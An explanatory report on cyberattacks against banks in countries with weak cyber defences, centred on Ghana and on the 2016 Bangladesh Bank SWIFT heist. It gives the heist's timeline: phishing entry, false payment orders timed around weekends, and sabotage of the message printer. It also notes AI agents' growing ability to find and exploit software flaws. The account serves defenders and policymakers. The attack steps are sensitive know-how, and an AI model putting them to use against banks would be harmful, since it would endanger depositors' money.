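# AI-enabled cyberattacks on banks in countries with thin cyber defence capacity

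## What are the systems under attack, and who defends them?

In late November 2026, cyberattacks hit Ghana's financial system while several of its banks had outages lasting about a week (Greig, *Ghana warns of cyberattacks on financial system amid banking disruptions*, 2026). Ghana's banks, like those in many other African and Asian countries, keep their accounts in software, reach foreign banks mainly through a single message network, and reach each other through a payment switch, the system that routes card, cash machine and interbank payments within a country. That switch and a few banks handle most of the economy's money. Thin cyber defence capacity means having too few security staff, tools, rules and supervisors for systems this important. Most countries with thin capacity are what the International Monetary Fund (IMF) calls emerging market and developing economies (EMDEs).

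This section uses only facts that officials, courts and established publications have made public. It describes attacks only in as much detail as defenders and policymakers need, and gives no instructions for carrying them out.

### A payment abroad

Suppose a trader in Accra owes a supplier in Germany 20,000 dollars. She orders the payment at a branch or in her bank's app. The bank checks who she is and whether she has the money. Its core banking system, the software that keeps the record of every account, then lowers her balance by the equivalent in cedis, Ghana's currency. At this point the bank has only updated its own records, and no dollars have moved.

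A bank in Accra will usually hold its dollars and other foreign currency in an account at a larger bank abroad, called its correspondent bank, which makes payments on the Accra bank's instructions. Most cross-border payments run through such relationships, according to the CPMI, a committee that sets international standards for payment systems. The instructions travel over Swift, a cooperative based in Belgium that connects more than 12,500 institutions and carries over 53 million messages on an average day. Swift's *Who we are* states that the cooperative transmits the messages but does not move money.

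So the trader's bank sends a SWIFT message to its correspondent. The correspondent confirms that the message carries the right credentials and that the account covers the sum, then lowers the Accra bank's dollar balance. If the supplier's bank also has an account there, the correspondent credits it. If not, the payment passes through one or more other banks, in what the CPMI calls a payment chain. Chains tend to be short, with 86% of SWIFT payments going directly or through one intermediary. Finally, the supplier's bank credits the supplier.

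According to Swift, 75% of payments reach the receiving bank within ten minutes and 90% within an hour. The remaining delays often come after that, before the receiving bank credits its customer. Such a delay is a nuisance for a supplier waiting to be paid, but it may be the last good chance to recover the money when a bank has just discovered a payment it didn't mean to send.

### A payment at home

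Two banks in the same country can settle payments at their central bank, so they don't need a correspondent bank. According to the World Bank, most countries have traditionally run four kinds of system for domestic payments: one for large and urgent payments, a clearing house for bulk payments such as salaries, a card system, and a system linking electronic wallets. Newer instant payment services let the recipient use the money within seconds.

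In Ghana, one company, Ghana Interbank Payment and Settlement Systems (GhIPSS), runs most of these systems. It is a wholly owned subsidiary of the central bank, the Bank of Ghana, and its platforms connect cash machines, shop terminals, bank accounts and mobile wallets.

*Implementing Instant Payments in Ghana* (Hesse, 2024) describes the main features of an instant transfer. The payer enters the recipient's account details and checks the name that appears. Once the payer confirms, the payer's bank deducts the amount from the payer's balance, the switch passes the instruction to the recipient's bank, and that bank makes the money available immediately. The banks settle later. If Bank A's customers have sent 10 million cedis to Bank B's customers, and 7 million have gone the other way, Bank A owes Bank B 3 million. Until Bank A pays, Bank B is letting its customers spend money that it has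 not yet received.

Small institutions use the instant payment platform through larger ones. Of the 178 institutions that Hesse counted on the platform, 23 were full-scale banks, which settle for themselves. The other 155 were rural banks and savings and loans companies, each of which needs one of the 23 to sponsor it for settlement. Trouble at a rural bank can therefore affect its sponsor.

The instant transfer service grew from 41,795 payments in 2017 to about 115 million in 2023. According to GhIPSS's *Beyond the Numbers*, the company processed 319.85 million transactions across all its platforms in the first half of 2026, worth more than 1 trillion cedis. That is roughly 1.8 million transactions a day through one operator.

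### A payment by basic phone

Mobile money is an account held with a phone company or its partner rather than with a bank. Customers can use it with a basic phone and need no bank account. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, uses these features in *Mobile Money accounted for $2 trillion in transactions in 2025* to distinguish mobile money from mobile banking, in which customers use a phone to access an ordinary bank account. Human agents, often small shopkeepers, take in cash and pay it out.

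Many customers reach these accounts through USSD, a menu service built into the phone network. The user opens the menu by dialling a short code that starts with a star and ends with a hash. Telerivet's *What Is USSD and Why It Still Matters for Mobile Services* explains that the session runs over the network's signalling channel, so it works without internet access on any phone that can make calls. To send money, the customer picks "transfer" and enters the recipient's number, the amount and a PIN. The phone company's gateway passes the request to the mobile money system, which subtracts the amount from the sender's wallet and adds it to the recipient's. The recipient can then spend the money by phone or collect cash from an agent. If the two wallets belong to different providers, the payment goes through the national switch, with the same name check and instant credit as a transfer between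 banks.

Banks also offer USSD menus so customers without smartphones can check a balance or make a transfer. These menus can fail in more places than a bank's app on a good internet connection, because they depend on both the bank's own systems and the phone company's gateway. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, points out that they also need a steady signal throughout the session. The importance of USSD varies by country. In Nigeria, phone apps have overtaken it, according to TechCabal's *Apps have taken over USSD in ₦104 trillion mobile payment boom*.

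Mobile money is still growing. *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026) puts the value of transactions in 2025 at 2.1 trillion dollars, of which 1.4 trillion passed through services in Sub-Saharan Africa. Customers used only 593 million of the 2.3 billion registered accounts in a given month, so the number of registered accounts overstates how many people depend on mobile money. But almost 190 million adults in low- and middle-income countries had no other formal account in 2024, so they have no bank to fall back on if their provider stops working.

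### Theft and disruption

An attacker who reaches these systems can do different kinds of damage, and the difference decides whether anyone loses money for good.

A false instruction is an order to pay that no authorised person gave. In February 2016 hackers got into the network of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and sent SWIFT messages directing the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out Bangladesh's money. The messages carried valid authentication, so they looked to the New York bank like orders from its customer. The hackers stole 81 million dollars, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. The theft is not in dispute, but the claim that North Korea was behind it is an allegation in a criminal complaint. Recovering the money depended on people in other countries.

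Thieves create a false balance by altering the core banking system, or the ledger behind a mobile wallet, so that an account shows money that nobody paid in. The bank loses nothing until the cash-out, when the thieves turn the false balance into money they can keep. A bank that compares its records often enough has a chance to catch the mismatch before then.

An outage stops customers from seeing or using their money, shops from taking payment, and employers from paying wages, but it takes no money from accounts, and every balance may still be correct. The *Cyber Lexicon* (2023) defines two terms that help here. It was published by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Integrity means that information is accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised users can access it. False instructions and false balances damage integrity,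 whereas an outage damages availability. When the Bank of Ghana said that nothing suggested customers' deposits had been compromised, it was referring to integrity, at a time when availability had visibly failed.

A failed software update can look much the same to a customer as a break-in, so an outage does not prove an attack. The Financial Stability Board deliberately counts harmful events with no malicious cause as cyber incidents, because most financial authorities already used the term that way. A national count of "cyber incidents" may include both failed updates and break-ins.

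Published figures often also mix up fraud against customers, intrusion into a bank, and disruption of its services. In customer fraud, for example, a caller posing as bank staff talks a customer out of a PIN and empties the account. The bank's systems have worked as designed, and the customer usually bears the loss. An intrusion means that someone has got into the bank's own computers, whether or not they have taken anything yet. Disruption means that services stop. It does not always require an intrusion, because attackers can swamp a bank's website with traffic from thousands of machines.

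Fraud against customers and intrusions into banks can overlap. The Bangladesh theft was an intrusion that began with deceptive emails, the same kind of trick that fraudsters play on customers. The two still need different remedies, such as protecting servers against intrusion and warning customers about callers who ask for their PINs. The growing fraud reported by mobile money providers in Storchi's survey is a serious problem for their customers, but it is weak evidence of how many banks attackers have entered.

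### Some terms from security and AI

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. It is usually a mistake in software, but the Financial Stability Board's definition also covers weak controls, which would include a rule that lets one employee approve a large transfer alone. A flaw that no defender knows about yet is called a zero-day vulnerability.

A patch is a software update that removes a flaw. It protects a bank only after the bank installs it, and careful banks test it first because a bad update to a core banking system can cause an outage.

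Ransomware is malicious software that makes a system or its data unusable until the victim pays. A bank that keeps clean, separate copies of its records can rebuild without paying, but its services may stay down while it does so.

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), describes how the most advanced systems can find a vulnerability, write the code that exploits it and carry out the attack. Defenders can also use these systems to find and repair flaws in their own software. An agent swarm is a group of many agents working together. Ghana's central bank used the phrase for the threat it faced, according to GhanaWeb's *BoG uncovers 'sophisticated' cyber-attack behind banking disruptions* (2026).

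### The defenders

The bank's own security staff do most of the daily work of defending its systems. They install patches, decide who may log in to what, and look for signs that someone has broken in. Larger banks will also have a security operations centre, a team that watches their systems around the clock. The accountants who compare the bank's books with statements from its correspondent bank may be the first to notice a payment that nobody ordered. SWIFT sets security rules for the institutions on its network, but each bank has to protect its own connection.

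Bank staff can't install a patch until someone writes it, and for a core banking system that is normally the software vendor, so even a bank with good staff stays exposed if its vendor is slow. Adrian and colleagues see this as a particular weakness of emerging market and developing economies, where banks rely more on small vendors for custom-made applications and may wait longer for fixes.

The supervisor, usually the central bank, licenses and inspects banks but does not monitor their systems in real time. It can make demands of every bank at once, by setting minimum standards before an attack and by imposing measures during one, such as the lower daily transaction limits that Ghana brought in. Ghana's central bank also owns the payment switch, so it is responsible for a system that all the banks it inspects need.

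A CERT, or computer emergency response team, warns of attacks and helps victims respond. The Financial Stability Board defines it as a team within one organisation. A national CERT does the same job for a whole country, and can warn one bank about a recent attack on another if the victim has reported it. Most of these bodies work together during a serious attack. Ghana's central bank, for example, worked with the national Cyber Security Authority, the banks, the payment companies and GhIPSS, according to allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026).

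The correspondent bank, which is in another country and answers to another supervisor, is also a defender. It is easily overlooked because the customer accounts and computers under attack are not its own. It holds the foreign currency and can delay a payment that looks wrong, such as one that is far larger than usual or goes to a recipient the sending bank has never paid before. It cannot see whether the trader in Accra placed the order, so it has to ask her bank, and somebody there has to be at work to answer.

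## How thin is the defence in these countries?

How many people a bank employs and what its supervisor requires determine whether anyone is at work to answer a correspondent bank's question. Few figures exist on banks' security teams, but more is known about supervisors because the IMF has surveyed them twice.

### What supervisors report

*How can companies manage the increase in cyberthreats?* (Adrian and Ferreira, 2023) reports results from an IMF survey of central banks and supervisors in 51 countries. Of these authorities, 56% had no national cyber strategy for the financial sector, 42% had no dedicated regulation on cyber or technology risk, and 54% had no dedicated regime for reporting incidents. In 68%, the supervision department had no specialist unit for these risks, and 64% either did not require banks to test their defences or gave no guidance on how to do so.

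These gaps weaken bank supervision. An inspector without specialist training can ask a bank whether it installs patches promptly, but may not be able to judge the answer. A supervisor that receives no incident reports may learn of a break-in from the newspapers, too late to warn other banks.

*Strengthening Cybersecurity* (Ravikumar, 2025) compares the 2021 and 2023 rounds of the survey. Adrian and Ferreira's figures probably come from the 2021 round, although Ravikumar counts 53 replies to it. For the 2023 round, the IMF approached 90 countries and received 74 replies. The shares below come from Ravikumar's figures.

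| Share of authorities without | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber strategy for the financial sector | 60% | 53% |
| A specialist cyber risk unit, in any department | 50% | 54% |
| A testing requirement that comes with guidance | 66% | 61% |
| A dedicated incident reporting regime | 57% | 51% |
| Clear legal power to inspect banks' suppliers on site | 58% | 51% |

The table's figure for specialist units in 2021 is lower than Adrian and Ferreira's 68% because it also counts units outside the supervision department.

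Individual countries are improving faster than the survey totals suggest. Overall progress looks slow, and countries seem to have gone backwards on specialist units, probably because the mix of countries that answered changed. Low- and lower-middle-income countries sent 26 of the 53 replies in 2021 but 47 of the 74 in 2023, and specialist units are much rarer in the poorest countries. Ravikumar also scored each country's preparedness from 0 to 5, using 15 of the survey's 42 questions. The average rose from 2.8 to 3.0 across all replies, but from 2.9 to 3.3 among the 32 countries that answered both times. Ravikumar treats a score above 3 as reasonable preparedness, and the averages for Africa and for Asia were below 3 in both rounds.

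In 2023, about 30% of the authorities surveyed had no process for dealing with a cyber incident at a bank they supervised. A third relied solely on individual staff to keep up with new threats on their own initiative, mostly without coordination. More than a quarter carried out no on-site examinations of cyber risk. Nearly all used free webinars and online courses to train supervisors, and 45% had no formal plan for building supervisors' skills.

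The authorities assessed themselves, and the IMF did not ask for documents to support their answers. A central bank could report having a strategy that it did not use. The survey is therefore more likely to overstate these countries' defences than to understate them.

IMF staff give a similar account in *Good Practices in Cyber Risk Regulation and Supervision* (Gaidosch, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 108 technical assistance missions to emerging market and developing economies over four years. They found that many of the countries now have strong rules but lack the people and expertise to check that banks follow them. Most were still trying to build a specialist unit, and most had yet to run a simulated cyber crisis. The missions went to countries that had asked for help, and those countries may not be typical. In a survey reported in Banking Exchange's *As cyber attacks rise,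 85% of central banks are conducting cyber risk*, a large majority of central banks did run exercises, so results like these depend heavily on which countries take part.

### National scores

The best-known comparison of whole countries makes these defences look much stronger. ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) gives 194 countries a score out of 100 for their laws, technical bodies, national organisation, training and cooperation. Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania, Bangladesh and Pakistan are all in the top tier, which requires at least 95 points. Canada and Switzerland are in the second tier, and Nigeria and New Zealand are in the third.

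The index records whether a measure exists, and the ITU warns that it does not assess the quality of what countries do, so it does not show that a bank in Accra is harder to break into than one in Zurich. A government gets credit for passing a cybercrime law or setting up a response team, even if the team has too few staff to answer calls at night. The ITU checks countries' evidence, which makes the index stronger than a survey of opinions, but the index still measures commitment. Ghana was in the top tier, and its central bank had issued a cyber security directive, well before the week of outages in November 2026.

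The index is more useful for showing change and whether specific measures exist. Africa has advanced more than any other region since 2021, according to the ITU. Nairametrics' *ITU lists Nigeria among Tier 3 countries in Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) reported that the average least developed country has reached the level that many other developing countries had in 2021. But in 2024 only 46% of low-income countries had a working national CERT that a bank could call after discovering a break-in, compared with 89% of high-income countries.

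The ITU also cites data on adoption of DNSSEC, a safeguard that lets a computer check that the answer to an internet address lookup is genuine. These data do not rely on what governments report. In November 2023, 0.43% of African providers had adopted DNSSEC, compared with 11.28% in Europe. The figures cover internet services in general, so they are only a rough guide to banks, but they suggest a far wider gap in practice than the tiers do. The ITU is preparing a sixth edition of the index.

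### Security staff

The most quoted figure on staff is global. ISC2, a professional association for security workers, estimates that the world needs another 4.8 million of them to fully secure its businesses, according to Computer Weekly. An earlier estimate, in the World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns*, was 4 million. The workforce grew by 8.7% from 2022 to 2023, but the shortage grew by 12.6%, according to figures that the ITU cites.

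None of these figures shows how the shortage is split between rich and poor countries. They also measure the need for staff rather than the number of jobs on offer, and a bank that needs a security team but can't afford one may have no vacancies.

Supervisors have trouble with staffing as well as money. Gaidosch and colleagues describe authorities that can't fill approved posts and struggle to keep the specialists they train. They advise small countries to have at least two people working on cyber risk, so that someone can question each judgement.

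Two examiners could cover only a small part of the banking sector in a country the size of Ghana. Hesse counted 23 full-scale banks on the country's instant payment platform. If the pair needed a month to examine each bank properly, they would take almost two years to visit all 23 once, and would have no time for the 155 rural banks and savings and loans companies, or for any incidents. The Bank of Ghana may well employ more examiners than this. Ravikumar publishes totals for groups of countries, and the ITU counts measures, so neither shows how many security staff work at the central bank in Accra or Dhaka, or what their budget is. The best public data cover rules and organisation, although thin capacity mainly means a shortage of people and money.

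### Why patches arrive late

Banks in poor and rich countries run much of the same software, including operating systems, databases and cloud services, so a flaw in one of these products exposes banks in both at once. Adrian and colleagues argue that emerging market and developing economies therefore have about the same exposure to shared technology as rich countries, but fewer resources to defend it.

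When a software maker releases a patch, each bank has to find out which of its machines run the affected product, which is hard without an accurate list of them. It should then try the patch on a test system, choose a time when an interruption would do the least harm, install it, and check that everything still works. A large bank has staff who do only this. At a small bank, the few employees who do it may also have to keep the branches online, which delays the patch.

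Waiting to install a patch is dangerous because its release also alerts attackers to the flaw. According to Adrian and colleagues, the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack has shortened markedly in recent years. A delay that was once tolerable may therefore be too long now.

Some of this can be fixed without expensive tools. Adrian and Ferreira state that most successful attacks result from routine lapses, such as missed patches and wrong security settings. If that still holds, a bank could remove much of its risk with an accurate list of its systems and someone with the time to keep them up to date. But thinly staffed banks often postpone routine work.

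### Small vendors and weak oversight

When a bank uses custom-made software, the delay starts earlier, at the vendor. A large software company can put many engineers on a serious flaw, and one fix serves thousands of customers. A small vendor that has built an application for a handful of banks may have only a few programmers who understand it. Replacing a core banking system is a major project, so the bank has little choice but to wait for the fix. Adrian and colleagues give no figures on how much longer flaws stay unfixed as a result.

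Few supervisors are in a position to press vendors to work faster, or even to find out which ones matter most. In Ravikumar's 2023 figures, 49% of authorities had the legal power to inspect a bank's suppliers on site, 24% did not, and the rest were unsure. Only a quarter reported cyber regulations that applied to suppliers. Only 8% had a map of the main technologies and connections their financial sector depended on, and 60% lacked the information to draw one.

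Without such a map, a supervisor may not know that several banks share a vendor until the vendor fails. In the United States in 2023, for example, a ransomware attack on one cloud IT provider caused outages at 60 credit unions at once, according to ITPro's *Financial services firms urged to bolster security capabilities amid surging threats*. A single shared vendor could matter much more in a country where a few banks hold most of the deposits than in one with thousands of lenders.

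### Do unusual or old systems protect a bank?

These countries may be less exposed than their staffing suggests. Adrian and colleagues themselves cite AI's limited effectiveness against bespoke systems as a mitigating factor. An attacker who has learned to exploit a common product can try the same attack on thousands of organisations. Learning the quirks of an application that only one bank uses helps only against that bank, and the attacker may have no copy of the code to study.

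The same note contains evidence against this. It describes advanced AI systems that can find and exploit flaws in old or specialised code, including code in programming languages that few human attackers know. Banks that run such code have had some protection because few people understood it, but an AI model that can read the language removes that protection.

Treating old systems and bespoke systems separately resolves part of the conflict. There is good evidence that AI can find flaws in old code. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. The FFmpeg flaw had gone undetected through more than a million automated test runs. These finds show that age does not make software safe. But both products are open source, meaning that anyone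 can read their code, so the finds are little evidence of how the model would perform against a private banking application it has never seen. The note gives no test results for bespoke systems.

Even if custom code does resist AI, it makes up only part of a bank's systems. A custom application still runs on a common operating system and usually stores its records in a common database. Intruders also may not need a flaw in the application. Adrian and colleagues note that the great majority of detected attacks involve no malicious software, and that the intruders move through authorised routes and trusted systems. An employee's stolen password works just as well on a custom system as on a standard one.

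Old systems also rarely stand alone now. A bank may have connected a core banking system from the 1990s to a phone app, a USSD menu and a national switch, none of which its designers had in mind. The OECD identifies both old systems and weak links between older and newer platforms as sources of risk in Asian emerging markets. In May 2026, India's finance ministry urged banks and insurers to strengthen their defences against AI threats to legacy systems, according to Regulation Asia, a compliance news service.

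A bespoke system probably makes a bank less likely to be hit by a mass attack on a common product. But it probably also leaves the bank vulnerable for longer to an attacker who targets it, because so few people can write the fix. That is poor protection for a country's largest bank, which has good reason to expect targeted attacks.

### Cash and manual checks

The other buffer Adrian and colleagues mention is the compensating control, a safeguard that makes up for a missing or weak one. A bank with poor monitoring software might have an employee phone the customer before any large transfer abroad, or compare the day's payments with its correspondent bank's statement every evening. Such checks cost little where wages are low, and an intruder in the computer system can't stop an employee from phoning a customer.

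Manual checks work best on payments that are few and large. Nobody can phone to confirm each of the millions of instant transfers that pass through Ghana's payment switch every year. The checks also need staff who feel free to delay an urgent payment, which may be hard for a junior clerk whose manager wants it sent.

People who keep cash at home can still buy food while their bank is down, so an outage of a few days should do less harm in an economy that still uses a lot of cash. This protection ends when the cash runs out, since withdrawing more usually requires a working bank, cash machine or mobile money agent. It is also shrinking as people move to mobile money. Holding cash does not protect the dollars that customers' banks keep abroad.

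The effect of either buffer is unknown. The IMF note gives no data on compensating controls and does not discuss cash as a defence. Both could plausibly limit the damage, but a supervisor would be unwise to count on them.

### The missing incident data

The most direct test of whether these countries are more exposed would be to compare how often attackers get into their banks, and how much they take, with the record in rich countries. Usable data for that comparison do not exist. About half of the authorities in Ravikumar's 2023 figures had no dedicated reporting regime. Some of these received reports under general operational risk rules, but 11% of all authorities had no reporting arrangement. More than half had no standard way to classify incidents by type and severity, and only 39% collected data on how often attacks happened and what they cost.

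Gaidosch and colleagues point out that financial firms hesitate to disclose incidents voluntarily because they fear for their reputations, and that reporting rules differ between regulators. Reported cyber incidents cost financial firms worldwide 12 billion dollars in direct losses over two decades, according to IMF figures cited by the World Economic Forum, but because of underreporting the true total is very likely much higher.

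A low number of reported attacks in an African or Asian country may mean that attackers have left its banks alone, that the banks did not notice attacks, or that nobody had to report them, so it is not evidence that the banks are safe. The available evidence indicates that these countries have fewer means to prevent, notice and recover from attacks, but nobody has shown that attackers strike them more often. When a country starts to require reports, its official count of incidents will probably jump, even if its defences are improving.

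## How did the SWIFT heists happen, and what stopped them?

Individual thefts are better documented than national totals, and the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh Bank in February 2016 is the best documented. FBI agent Shields (2018) gave the US government's account of the hackers in *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement supporting an arrest warrant. Reuters journalists Das and Spicer had already used interviews, police reports and payment messages to reconstruct what the banks did.

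### A year inside the bank

According to Shields, the hackers were researching Bangladeshi banks online by October 2014. On 29 January 2015 they sent ten emails to sixteen addresses at Bangladesh Bank, posing as a job applicant and inviting the reader to download a CV. They sent two more emails to ten recipients in February. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. By March the hackers had a hidden way back into the network, and these dozen emails may have been all they needed to get in.

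The hackers then waited months before stealing the money. In May 2015 accomplices opened four accounts under false names at a Manila branch of RCBC, a large Philippine bank. BBC journalists White and Lee report in *The Lazarus heist* that the applicants used fake driving licences and all claimed the same job title and salary, at different companies. Each account held 500 dollars and sat unused for almost nine months. White and Lee think the hackers delayed the theft to arrange a way out for the money, which fits the order of events. Bangladesh Bank had more than ten months to find the hackers during the delay but failed to do so.

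The bank was poorly equipped to detect the hackers. A Bangladeshi police forensics chief told Das and Spicer that it had no firewall and had connected the computers on its SWIFT network with second-hand switches costing 10 dollars each. Other Bangladeshi officials blamed SWIFT technicians, who they said had left openings when the bank connected a new domestic payment system. Reuters could not verify this, according to Fortune (2016), and SWIFT denied responsibility for how the bank had installed and run its connection. The officials' theory probably does not explain the original break-in, because the bank connected the new system in November 2015, about eight months after the hackers had established themselves in its network. A careless installation could still have made it easier for them to reach the SWIFT computers.

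Some investigators suspect that the hackers had help inside the bank. SWIFT executives raised the possibility in emails to the bank's governor within weeks of the theft, and a Bangladeshi government panel later suspected the same. The New Nation's *CID nears charges in BB reserve heist* reports an allegation that somebody in the bank's IT department knowingly opened the malicious file. In June 2026 police sent the attorney general a draft charge sheet naming 64 suspects, including the former governor and eight current or former central bank officials, according to The Financial Express' *CID submits draft chargesheet naming 64 individuals, entities* (2026). These accusations are unproven. The FBI's account of the break-in doesn't require an insider, though one could still have helped.

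In late January 2016 the hackers reached the computer that handled the bank's SWIFT messages. They logged in briefly several times over the following days, apparently as test runs.

### Thirty-five orders

The first false order reached the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held Bangladesh Bank's dollars, just before ten in the morning on Thursday 4 February. In Dhaka it was almost nine in the evening, and most of the staff had gone home. The order was for 20 million dollars, payable to an account in Sri Lanka. Another 34 orders followed over the next four hours, bringing the total to 951 million dollars, nearly everything in the account.

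The New York Fed rejected all 35 orders because they lacked the names of the correspondent banks that would pass the money on. The hackers corrected the format and sent the orders again the same day. The Fed's system automatically paid five of them, totalling $101 million. Of this, $20 million went to Sri Lanka and $81 million to the four accounts in Manila. The Fed held back the other 30 orders.

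The hackers' orders looked nothing like Bangladesh Bank's usual business. A source close to the bank told Das and Spicer that the bank had sent the Fed 285 payment instructions in the eight months to January 2016, or about 36 a month. The hackers sent about that many in a few hours. None of the 285 was for a payment to an individual, but most of the hackers' orders were. *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016) reports that some of the names on the four Manila payments also appeared on orders that the Fed held back.

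The Fed missed these signs mainly because it wasn't looking for them when it made payments. It handled about $800 billion of payments a day, most of them automatically. About ten people processed the requests from foreign central banks, and they mainly checked that requests were correctly formatted and authenticated, and looked for money laundering and breaches of US sanctions. The Fed usually looked for unusual patterns the day after it received the orders.

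The Fed stated that SWIFT had fully authenticated the instructions and that nobody had broken into the Fed's own systems, according to Fortune's *Here’s How the Fed Defended Allegations of Stolen Bangladesh Funds* (2016). It also held that its clients and SWIFT had the main responsibility for preventing unauthorised transfers. Both factual claims seem to be right, but authentication can't show who is using a client's credentials. Fed managers had understood this danger for years. The Daily Star's *Before BB heist, Fed feared cyber attacks* reported that they had worried that criminals might take over the computers of a foreign central bank with lax security, but had judged it unlikely.

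The Fed could have held every payment from Bangladesh Bank to an individual until somebody in Dhaka confirmed it by phone. On the source's figures, this simple rule would have stopped all four payments to Manila and caused no false alarms in the previous eight months. The figures come from the side that wanted compensation, and the Fed declined to comment on them. It is also easier to think of the right rule for one client after a theft than to write rules for some 250 account holders beforehand. Still, it is easy to know a central bank's habits well when it sends fewer than two payments a day.

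### Four days without an answer

The hackers timed the theft around weekends and a holiday in three countries. Bangladesh's weekend is Friday and Saturday, so the bank was closed on Friday while New York was open. By the time anyone in Dhaka understood what had happened, New York had closed for the weekend. Monday was the Lunar New Year, a public holiday in the Philippines.

Late on Thursday, New York time, Fed staff were worried enough to query 12 of the orders by SWIFT message. It was nearly four in the morning in Dhaka, and nobody there saw the query because the hackers had sabotaged the bank's message system. On Friday morning the duty manager found that the printer for SWIFT messages wasn't working, assumed it was an ordinary fault, and left at about a quarter past eleven. The Fed sent two more queries by SWIFT that day, one of them about four payments it had already made.

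Staff in Dhaka printed the messages at about half past twelve on Saturday, some 40 hours after the first false order. They could not use SWIFT to reach the Fed, so they emailed three times, using an address from its website, then phoned and sent a fax. The Fed staffed these channels only on weekdays. On Monday the bank got its SWIFT connection working and sent a message that New York staff would have found when they arrived at half past seven, almost 94 hours after the first order.

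That evening, the Fed told Bangladesh Bank it had alerted the correspondent banks. The accounts in Manila had been active since Friday, and most of the money had left them before RCBC acted on a request to freeze it.

The Fed did not try to reach Dhaka any other way that weekend, according to Das and Spicer, although a former employee thought the size of the orders should have prompted it to. It has since set up a 24-hour hotline for its account holders. A hotline costs less than most security projects, and that Saturday it would have helped Bangladesh Bank more than a better firewall.

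### What halted the other payments

A spelling mistake, the best-known explanation for the hackers' failure, stopped only the 20 million dollars sent to Sri Lanka, about 2% of what they tried to take.

The hackers misspelt "foundation" in the name of the payee, a charity called the Shalika Foundation. Deutsche Bank, which was routing the payment, noticed the error and asked Bangladesh Bank about it, according to Fortune's *How a Typo Helped Stop a $1 Billion Bank Heist* (2016). Shields instead credits the recipient bank in Sri Lanka with stopping the money. Both accounts may be right, if the recipient bank held the payment while Deutsche Bank waited for a reply. No reply could have come before Saturday, because nobody in Dhaka was reading messages until then. In both accounts, someone at a bank outside Bangladesh looked at the payment before the payee could spend it.

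A different accident helped save the other 850 million dollars. The RCBC branch stands on Jupiter Street in Manila, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. Das and Spicer found that the match led the Fed to examine the orders more closely, which a person familiar with the Fed's handling called a "total fluke". Carolyn Maloney, a member of Congress who had questioned the Fed, also told White and Lee that the name had prompted the closer look.

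The word "Jupiter" can't fully explain why the Fed held the 30 orders, because Das and Spicer report that it also appeared in the four Manila payments that went through. Their sources date the Jupiter alarm to Friday, but the Fed had already queried 12 orders on Thursday, partly because the payees were individuals. Bentley reports the Fed's position that it held the 30 orders for sanctions review and only later judged them potentially fraudulent. In the earliest press reports, Bangladeshi officials didn't mention sanctions, and thought the number of orders and the private recipients had made the Fed suspicious.

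Most likely, the sanctions check put the orders in front of a person, who then noticed how odd they were. It is unclear why the same check did not hold the four Manila payments. Maloney told Das and Spicer that she planned to ask the Fed for a clearer explanation, and a source close to Bangladesh Bank told Reuters that the Fed could not give an answer.

None of these checks was designed to detect theft. The format check delayed the hackers by a few hours, but they got past it the same day. If the accomplices had opened their accounts at a branch on another street, the Fed might have paid out several hundred million dollars more.

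### Five other banks

Thieves have also sent false SWIFT orders from several smaller banks, but have kept much less of the money. The table compares five of these cases with the Bangladesh Bank heist.

| Bank | Date | Sum attempted (US dollars) | Sum lost (US dollars) | What stopped the payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tien Phong Bank, Vietnam | Late 2015 | Over 1.1 million | None | The bank spotted the orders and contacted the other parties |
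| Bangladesh Bank | February 2016 | 951 million | 81 million, before recoveries | Sanctions review in New York, and a query about a misspelt payee |
| Unnamed bank in Africa | 2016 | About 100 million | None in the end | Recipient banks in Asia returned the money at the bank's request |
| Far Eastern International Bank, Taiwan | October 2017 | About 60 million | Up to 0.5 million | The bank raised the alarm and got most of the money back from banks abroad |
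| NIC Asia Bank, Nepal | October 2017 | About 4.4 million | About 0.6 million | Banks abroad blocked the money at Nepal's request |
| City Union Bank, India | February 2018 | Nearly 2 million | About 1 million when the bank disclosed the theft | Banks abroad blocked two of the three payments |

Tien Phong Bank avoided any loss by immediately contacting the parties to the transfer, according to iTnews' *Vietnamese bank claims it foiled attempted SWIFT hack*. The bank connected to SWIFT through an outside company and thought hackers might have attacked that company's service, Fortune's *Vietnam Bank Says It Thwarted SWIFT Messaging Fraud Attempt* (2016) reported. Shields describes false orders in December 2015 at an unnamed Vietnamese bank with the same kind of outside connection. That bank is almost certainly Tien Phong.

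The attempt came about two months before the Bangladesh theft, but the bank didn't disclose it until May 2016, three months after the theft. A prompt warning to other SWIFT users might have led someone in Dhaka to investigate a broken printer more closely.

In the African case, the bank recovered all the stolen money, a sum larger than Bangladesh's final loss. The hackers had sent it to accounts in several Asian countries. Shields gives no dates for the transfers or the recall, so it is unclear whether the bank acted faster than Bangladesh Bank or the thieves were slower to empty the accounts.

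The smaller thefts in Nepal and India show what happens at ordinary commercial banks. In Nepal, thieves struck NIC Asia while it was closed for a festival, and the central bank then asked other countries to block the money. In India, City Union staff found three false payments when they compared the bank's records the next morning. Standard Chartered had already blocked one in New York and a Turkish bank blocked another, but the third, for $1 million, reached an account in China.

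Across the six cases, the thieves ordered transfers of about 1.1 billion dollars and got away with roughly 83 million. In the five cases other than Bangladesh Bank, they got about 2 million out of some 168 million, or little more than 1%. The US Department of Justice's *Three North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyberattacks* (2021) puts attempted SWIFT thefts by one group at more than 1.2 billion dollars from 2015 to 2019. Bangladesh Bank accounts for about four-fifths of that, so totals for this kind of crime depend heavily on a single weekend heist.

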